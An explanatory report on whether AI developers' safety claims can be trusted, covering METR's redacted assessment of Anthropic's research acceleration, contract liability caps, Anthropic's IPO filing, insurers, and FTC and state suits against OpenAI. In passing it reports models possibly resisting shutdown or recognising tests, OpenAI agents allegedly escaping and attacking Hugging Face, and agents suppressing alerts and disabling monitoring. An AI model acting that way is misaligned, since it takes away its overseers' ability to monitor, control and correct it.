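Legal powers haven't made bank examiners reliably strict. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi studied American banks that state and federal examiners inspect in turn, on a fixed schedule. They reported in 2014 that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings nearly twice as often as state examiners did. The schedule decided who came, so the difference can't be due to tougher examiners visiting weaker banks. The researchers found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. State examiners seem to have been more lenient partly because state officials worried more about the local economy. An auditor can therefore go easy on a company without any personal gain, much as METR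 and Redwood took into account developers' willingness to invite outsiders.

An auditor may also notice a problem without getting it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that supervisors had found many of the bank's weaknesses but hadn't made it fix them quickly enough. METR has even less power to make Anthropic fix anything. Unlike the bank examiners, it can tell the public what it finds, but redactions can limit how much it discloses.

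### How fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR conducted a different assessment at Anthropic, investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. If AI systems greatly accelerate the development of their successors, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work was separate from the embedded evaluation and had begun well before it, ETV Bharat reported.

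METR got a great deal of data from Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list, which includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, records of how efficient training had become, staff surveys and counts of the code employees had written. METR interviewed about 15 key employees on an agreed range of subjects that left out the most sensitive ones. It also worked closely with the two Anthropic researchers it considered best informed on this question. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive.

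METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main published evidence is an index that combines models' scores on many tests into a single number. The research organisation Epoch AI designed the index, and Anthropic calculates its own version. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

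Anthropic had published a lower figure of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three recent ones, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October. These internal models make it much less convincing to argue that there was one sudden jump, with the release of Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue this, and outsiders can't test the internal ones.

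METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that figure. If the pace has doubled, this estimate implies that without AI's help, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that the acceleration hadn't come from faster growth in training compute.

Employees gave much larger estimates of AI's effect. In informal polls in October, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little thought into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. A researcher who writes code in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

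The estimate of a doubling could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI may be improving faster than elsewhere. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration. But some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated gains in real use. METR saw no strong evidence of an obstacle that would stop progress within a year, but it wasn't confident about this because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it received more data.

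### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It could also disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and they did.

METR's report, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, has a table listing important evidence that METR could discuss and evidence that it couldn't. The table and other notes in the report cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, but METR warns that it could hardly describe some of them without revealing what had been redacted. Mowshowitz notes that the missing material includes METR's analysis of what might slow progress down. According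 to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration in AI development.

McCandlish accepted that Anthropic had redacted a lot and made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was warning about. This is a serious argument, because if a new training method had doubled Anthropic's pace, publishing it could let other developers speed up as much.

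As with the redactions in Anthropic's risk reports, though, readers can't tell how much the company would have removed if it had cared only about safety. It's also unclear whether publishing more would have helped the company commercially. Evidence of rapid progress might attract investors, but it might also embarrass a company whose chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down.

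METR states that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal for questions this important. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. METR's own team disagreed about some of it. Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe in the doubling, but this was a judgment, and other experts might have interpreted the same evidence differently.

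There are still reasons to take the conclusion seriously. METR had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, so the evidence went against its staff's expectations. It also published findings that didn't suit Anthropic. In its review of the August risk report, which came out the same day, METR wrote that the public version understated the acceleration. Some of its staff have gone further than its reports. Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which METR called only plausible in its review.

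Redactions had mattered much less in METR's earlier work. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that its August 2025 report on GPT-5 left out some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and a few other details, but that these omissions did not affect the conclusions. In October 2025 METR found Anthropic's redactions to its own sabotage report justified on balance. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI approved which private evidence appeared but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR said the report omitted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

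The change most likely happened because METR saw more valuable secrets in the autumn of 2026 than before. Deeper access may therefore produce reports that are better informed but harder for others to check. The hospital could find an audit based on little access but published in full easier to evaluate, and still learn less from it.

Anthropic could reduce this problem without helping its competitors by showing the full report to a second evaluator or a government institute, under the same duty of confidentiality, and letting them publish whether they agreed with METR. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress demand the unredacted version. A second reader wouldn't need new access to the company, so this would take much less work than repeating the investigation. The second reader could check METR's interpretation, but not whether Anthropic had given METR accurate data.

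METR's embedded team may be able to publish more, because the categories of information that Anthropic can ask it to remove don't obviously include how efficiently Anthropic trains its models or how many people work on a project. The new terms would make a real difference if a later report on the same subject came out mostly intact, but would change little if Anthropic decided that most of the evidence revealed how its models are built. By 23 November METR had listed no assessment newer than those of 5 November, so the terms were still untested. Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public that month, and buyers could read METR's conclusions about the company but not most of the evidence behind them.

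## Whether investors, insurers and courts penalise false safety claims

Outsiders who can't check a safety claim might still rely on it if the developer would lose more by misleading them than it could gain. That depends partly on how often outsiders discover false claims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false claim brings a developer $50 million in extra sales. If outsiders discover 40% of such claims, a penalty of more than $125 million each time would make lying unprofitable on average. If they discover only 4%, the penalty would have to exceed $1.25 billion. Penalising honest mistakes can also reduce them, because it gives companies a reason to check their claims before making them public.

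### What a customer can recover

A patient who gets harmful advice from a hospital's chatbot will probably blame the hospital. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 because its website's chatbot had misinformed him about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A deployer that loses such a case would want to recover the money from the model's supplier, but its contract may not allow that.

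In *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023), the Future of Life Institute compared the terms that OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI set for businesses using their models. All five supplied their services "as is", with no warranty of quality, reliability or accuracy, and refused liability for most kinds of damage. At least four capped their liability at $200 or less, or at the price the customer had paid. If a hospital paid $60,000 for a model and then owed a patient $3 million in damages, a cap equal to the price would let the hospital recover at most 2% of its loss from the developer.

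Some terms also made the customer compensate the developer. Anthropic's went furthest, requiring businesses to cover essentially any claim connected with their access to its models, even if they had followed the rules. The hospital could therefore have owed Anthropic money after an accident that Anthropic's model caused.

The institute was campaigning for the EU to regulate developers directly. Opponents argued that rules for deployers would be enough, because deployers would buy only from developers that guaranteed their models. The five sets of published terms are good evidence against that argument, although a large customer may negotiate better ones.

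Akerlof suggested guarantees as a remedy for the problem of bad used cars. A careful developer could offer to pay for harm from dangerous answers more cheaply than a careless one could, so buyers could treat the offer as evidence of care. Developers have made similar promises about copyright. Between October 2023 and January 2024, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to defend business customers against claims that a model's output infringed copyright, but this would not help a hospital whose chatbot gave the wrong dose.

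Developers have a fair reason to hesitate about a broader guarantee. The hospital writes the chatbot's instructions and chooses its leaflets, so the developer could have to pay for the hospital's mistakes. But that reason doesn't apply to facts the developer controls, such as whether it ran the tests it described on the version it is selling. Commercial contracts usually state that nothing outside the document forms part of the agreement, so a sentence in a system card is unlikely to count as a promise unless the hospital gets it written into the contract. Such clauses rarely protect a company that lied deliberately, but the hospital would have to prove what the developer knew.

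### What Anthropic told investors

Investors have a stronger claim when a company sells shares to the public. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies must submit before such a sale. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the filing devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, or about 28%. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had devoted 38 of the 277 pages in its prospectus to risks, or about 14%.

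Anthropic warned that its models might resist being shut down or gain access to other people's systems. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company acknowledged it could not guarantee that its safeguards were adequate or that it would correctly identify which abilities to restrict. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the company's warning that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

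In an earlier draft, which Wang and Soni of Reuters read in September, Anthropic described its models' possible awareness of being tested as "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It added that it might not discover some abilities until a model was in use and had caused a serious incident. This is blunter than what customers are usually told, and it applies to the results in Anthropic's own system cards.

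The same draft did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research. Earlier that month, the company had said that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. That figure leaves out salaries and can't show whether spending is rising. An investor deciding how seriously to take Anthropic's emphasis on safety would probably find the amount spent more useful than additional warnings.

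Mowshowitz thought that in the October filing Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it treated making models behave as intended mostly as an ordinary business risk. He also noted that Anthropic presented using AI to build better AI as essential to keeping up with its rivals. Investors were therefore funding the activity that METR, a few days later, judged might already have passed Anthropic's own warning threshold.

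A long list of risks is partly a legal precaution, because courts are less likely to call an optimistic statement misleading if specific warnings accompany it. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose many risks. Anthropic's warning that its filters could be circumvented, outdated or accidentally disabled would be true whether that happened once a decade or once a week, so investors can learn very little from it about how often to expect such failures.

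A warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for continuing to warn about possible security problems without revealing a flaw it had found in its social network, Google+. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. Anthropic's filters had failed to run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, but the company had published this in August, so an investor would struggle to argue that Anthropic had hidden it.

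### Public shares and private rounds

American law treats a false statement in a public offering much more strictly than one in a private funding round. The table gives the main differences under federal law.

| | Public offering | Private round |
|---|---|---|
| What investors must prove | An important statement in the registration documents was false or misleadingly incomplete | The statement was false, the company knew or was reckless, they relied on it, and it caused their loss |
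| Who may have to pay | The company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares | Whoever made the false statement |
| What investors can see beforehand | The prospectus and other public information | Whatever they can negotiate |

A company that goes public can't excuse a false statement by showing that it was an honest mistake. Its directors and banks can escape liability if they investigated properly. The banks on Anthropic's offering, which included Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, therefore had a financial reason to question the company's claims. But they are used to checking accounts and contracts, and may not have been able to judge whether a model was concealing its abilities.

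Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it had sold its shares at $83 each. Suppose a buyer discovers that the company misdescribed its safeguards, and sues when the price has fallen to $60. The buyer could claim $23 per share, minus any part of the fall that Anthropic proves had another cause. If holders of all 980 million shares could do the same, the total would be about $22.5 billion. That would be a serious penalty even for a company of this size, but investors could recover the money only if the truth came out and the share price fell. If a false claim harmed patients without affecting profits, shareholders might lose no money and so have nothing to recover.

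Private investors can instead write promises into their contracts and ask to see confidential material. A large investor may therefore learn more than the public does but have a weaker legal claim if that information is false. OpenAI is still putting off a public offering, which Altman called "ill-advised" in September, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman* (2026). Waiting may give OpenAI more freedom to delay a release, but it also postpones the date when the company becomes legally responsible for the claims in a prospectus.

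Safe Superintelligence is a more extreme case. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company in June 2024 to build safe AI that surpasses people. According to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, it raised $1 billion within four months and later reached a reported valuation of $32 billion. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia bought a substantial stake in the company, which Dina (2026) called "a lab with no product" in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. Singh puts total funding at $8 billion, while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts it at $7 billion.

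The company seems to have published no safety framework, and nobody outside can test a model until it releases one. The first investors could have known Sutskever's record, his stated aim and his plan to release nothing before reaching it, which he presented as protection from commercial pressure. They could hardly have seen test results, since the company was only months old. Nvidia, which invested later, reportedly got rare access to the company's confidential research and seemed satisfied that it had made important progress (Yu, 2026, *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*). But progress towards a more capable system isn't evidence that the system will be safe, and Nvidia had another reason to invest, because the company had mainly used Google's chips and would now use Nvidia's.

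None of these investors could easily sue over the word "safe" in the company's name, because it describes a goal, and failing to reach a goal doesn't necessarily mean the company lied about it. The investors may also have cared less about safety than about owning part of a valuable technology. Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 new research companies of this kind, which had together raised $23 billion although fewer than 35% had released anything commercial.

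### Whether investors have punished failures

Known safety failures haven't stopped developers from raising money. In March 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $840 billion. Its models broke into Hugging Face in July, and by November it was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins in July and the gap in its filters in August. It then carried out the largest share offering on record, and its shares closed 17.1% above the offer price on their first day.

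OpenAI and Anthropic might have been worth more without these failures, and both were growing so quickly that a modest penalty would be hard to detect. Prospective buyers did lower their estimates of Anthropic's value during the autumn, from as much as $2 trillion to between $1.1 trillion and $1.3 trillion. The Paypers links the first reduction to a briefing on the company's finances and the second to a 6.4% fall in the Nasdaq 100 index on 5 November. METR published its doubts about Anthropic's research threshold the same day, but the fall affected a hundred companies, so it doesn't show how investors judged Anthropic's safety claims.

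Investors may also punish companies for another developer's failure. Anthropic warned in its filing that an incident involving any frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to rules that hurt its business. If careful developers share the damage from a careless one's failure, the careless one has less reason to improve.

Public shareholders can't easily overrule managers either. Mowshowitz explains that a single share entrusted to Anthropic's founders carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many shares the public buys. A shareholder who distrusts the company's safety claims can sell or sue, but can't win a vote against the founders on how much testing to do.

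### What insurers need to know

An insurer loses money if it believes a false safety claim, so the price it charges could be a useful signal to others. To set that price, it needs to estimate how often failures will happen and how much each will cost. In the earlier example, the hospital's chatbot had 500 conversations a year about overdose or self-harm and gave a dangerous answer in one of every 10,000 such conversations. If each dangerous answer costs $1 million, the average loss is $50,000 a year. If the true failure rate is ten times higher, the average loss is $500,000 a year. An insurer watching only that hospital would find it as hard to tell the two rates apart as the hospital does.

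Insurers can often cope with this kind of uncertainty by covering many customers. If 10,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year, the insurer will pay about $100 million a year on average. As long as the claims are independent, it will pay between $80 million and $120 million in about 95% of years. But if all the hospitals use the same model and a bad update makes every chatbot fail together, the insurer might pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining year. The average is the same, but few insurers could survive a $10 billion loss.

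Several insurers have sought to avoid the problem by not covering AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that adds the broadest one to a business's general liability policy no longer has to pay for injuries arising from generative AI. Two months earlier, the Financial Times had reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were asking regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. The hospital should check its policies for these exclusions, because it may have bought its insurance before it had a chatbot.

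Other insurers do offer cover, and they generally test the system first. Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy in 2025 with insurers from the Lloyd's of London market. Armilla measures how well a customer's AI system performs, and the policy pays if the system later gets substantially worse and causes a loss. A fall from 95% to 85% correct answers might qualify. The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold guarantees of AI performance since 2018, and it also examines the system's results first. A newer firm, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with a standard that requires audits and regular attempts to make the system misbehave.

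These insurers look at how a particular system performs in a particular job, as the hospital would in an acceptance test, and don't seem to treat the developer's system card as enough. They have money at stake if the test is poor, so an insurer's quote would give the hospital some independent evidence about its chatbot. But the insurer would have no duty to publish what it found, so if it refused to cover the chatbot, another clinic using the same model might never hear about it.

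Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Mowshowitz, and its share of the offering came to about $79 billion before costs. If one of its models caused $1 trillion of damage, Anthropic could pay only a fraction of it. A company has less financial reason to prevent harm beyond what it can pay for, so liability is least effective against the catastrophes that safety frameworks are supposed to prevent.

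### When a safety claim is deceptive

Public authorities can act even if no customer or investor has lost money. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so a developer that advertised a failure rate without having measured it could break the law even if the figure was right.

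This rule works best on precise claims. In 2025 the FTC accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting text written by AI, of advertising 98% accuracy when an independent test had found 53%. Workado accepted an order not to make such claims without evidence. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas investigated a claim even closer to the hospital's problem. Pieces Technologies, which sold software that summarised patients' records for hospitals, had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces disagreed, but settled without a fine and promised to explain its measurements more clearly.

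Vaguer statements are harder to challenge. Someone could test Workado's 98% figure, but few courts would know how to test a promise to "take safety seriously". OpenAI's claim that Astra is "better aligned" than its predecessor falls between the two. It sounds like an opinion, but OpenAI supported it with a count of serious flags, and a regulator could ask whether that count was a reasonable basis.

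On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, for possible unfair or deceptive acts (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The next day, Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026) noted that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation. By mid-October the FTC had subpoenaed both companies for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and marketing (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*), and it reportedly planned to question their top executives.

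FTC subpoenas could matter more than any eventual penalty, because the agency can demand internal records that customers never see and compare them with what the company told the public. For a first deceptive claim, the FTC usually obtains an order rather than a fine. If the company breaks the order, the FTC can seek more than $50,000 per violation.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, then let it reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and help people plan violence, while telling parents that it was safe. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that the states want financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's safety practices, and that Arkansas also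 wants limits on models that improve themselves. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that several complaints concern children under 13, and that the states say OpenAI presented ChatGPT as suitable for them.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, including parental controls and break reminders. It added that no system can be perfect and that it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states' claims remain allegations. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) notes that the states refer to earlier suits by bereaved families, and that those suits don't establish OpenAI's liability either.

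California's suit, which followed on 16 November, bears more directly on unpublished testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The complaint calls those assurances misleading because, it alleges, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta also claims that OpenAI broke its internal policies and admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

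OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out one company over a problem that every major developer had identified. He cited OpenAI's stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it had published since July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI had itself called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Nobody disputes that the attack happened. The court will have to decide what OpenAI had told people about its testing, whether that was misleading, and whether the danger amounted to a public nuisance.

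The size of any penalty is very uncertain. California's law on unfair competition allows up to $2,500 for each violation, and judges have wide discretion in counting violations. If a million Californians saw one misleading statement, the maximum could be $2,500 or $2.5 billion, depending on whether the judge counts the statement once or once for each person who saw it. California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices the state is challenging.

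States have obtained large sums from technology companies before. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the October suits came after Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety. That is about 9% of Meta's 2025 revenue. A company would notice a penalty of that size, but a settlement doesn't establish that its safety claims were false. Settlements can also take years. Forty-two attorneys general had sued Meta over similar concerns in 2023, and a model that a hospital buys today will be out of use well before three years have passed.

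Bonta's complaint also suggests that legal powers don't guarantee access to a developer's records. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with his office. If the case continues, a judge can order the company to produce more, so California may eventually learn things about OpenAI's testing that no customer or auditor has been able to find out.

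### More accurate or only more guarded

A developer can reduce its legal risk by making its claims more accurate or by making fewer of them. Anthropic faced this choice when it wrote its prospectus. The State of AI, a commentary site, argued that describing the dangers as the company's own staff do would give every hostile lawyer a useful document. But a reassuring prospectus would have contradicted Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher who had publicly put the chance that AI kills humans within a decade above 10%.

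Fear of lawsuits may lead ordinary companies to disclose bad news sooner, but research suggests they disclose less after being sued. Douglas Skinner found in 1994 that companies told investors in advance about roughly 25% of very bad quarterly results, but fewer than 10% of other results. He thought fear of lawsuits was part of the reason, since shareholders find it harder to sue over bad news they heard early. In 2009, Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk studied 827 lawsuits over companies' disclosures and found that the companies generally gave investors less information after being sued.

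In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Outsiders learnt about this serious weakness because OpenAI disclosed it, and Bonta cited the report in his California case against the company. OpenAI could conclude that disclosing weaknesses increases its legal risk, and other developers now have a reason to keep similar weaknesses to themselves.

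The law can counter this by penalising silence as well. California and New York require some publication, so a large developer can't avoid legal risk there by publishing nothing. It can still write vaguely, and a vague claim is less useful to the hospital than a precise one that might be wrong. "Our safeguards may not always be effective" is hard to prove false in court, but it gives buyers and regulators nothing they can check, unlike "the filter missed 12 of 5,000 dangerous requests".

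Aviation handles the same tension by separating investigation from blame. In the United States, people who sue over a plane crash cannot use the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board, the agency that investigates it, as evidence. Airlines and manufacturers can still be sued, but they have less reason to fear the agency's findings. A similar rule for AI could stop plaintiffs from using a developer's prompt report of its own failure against it, but leave the developer fully liable if the report was false or came only after someone else had discovered the problem. Victims might find some cases harder to prove under such a rule, but they would also hear about more of the failures that only developers now know about.
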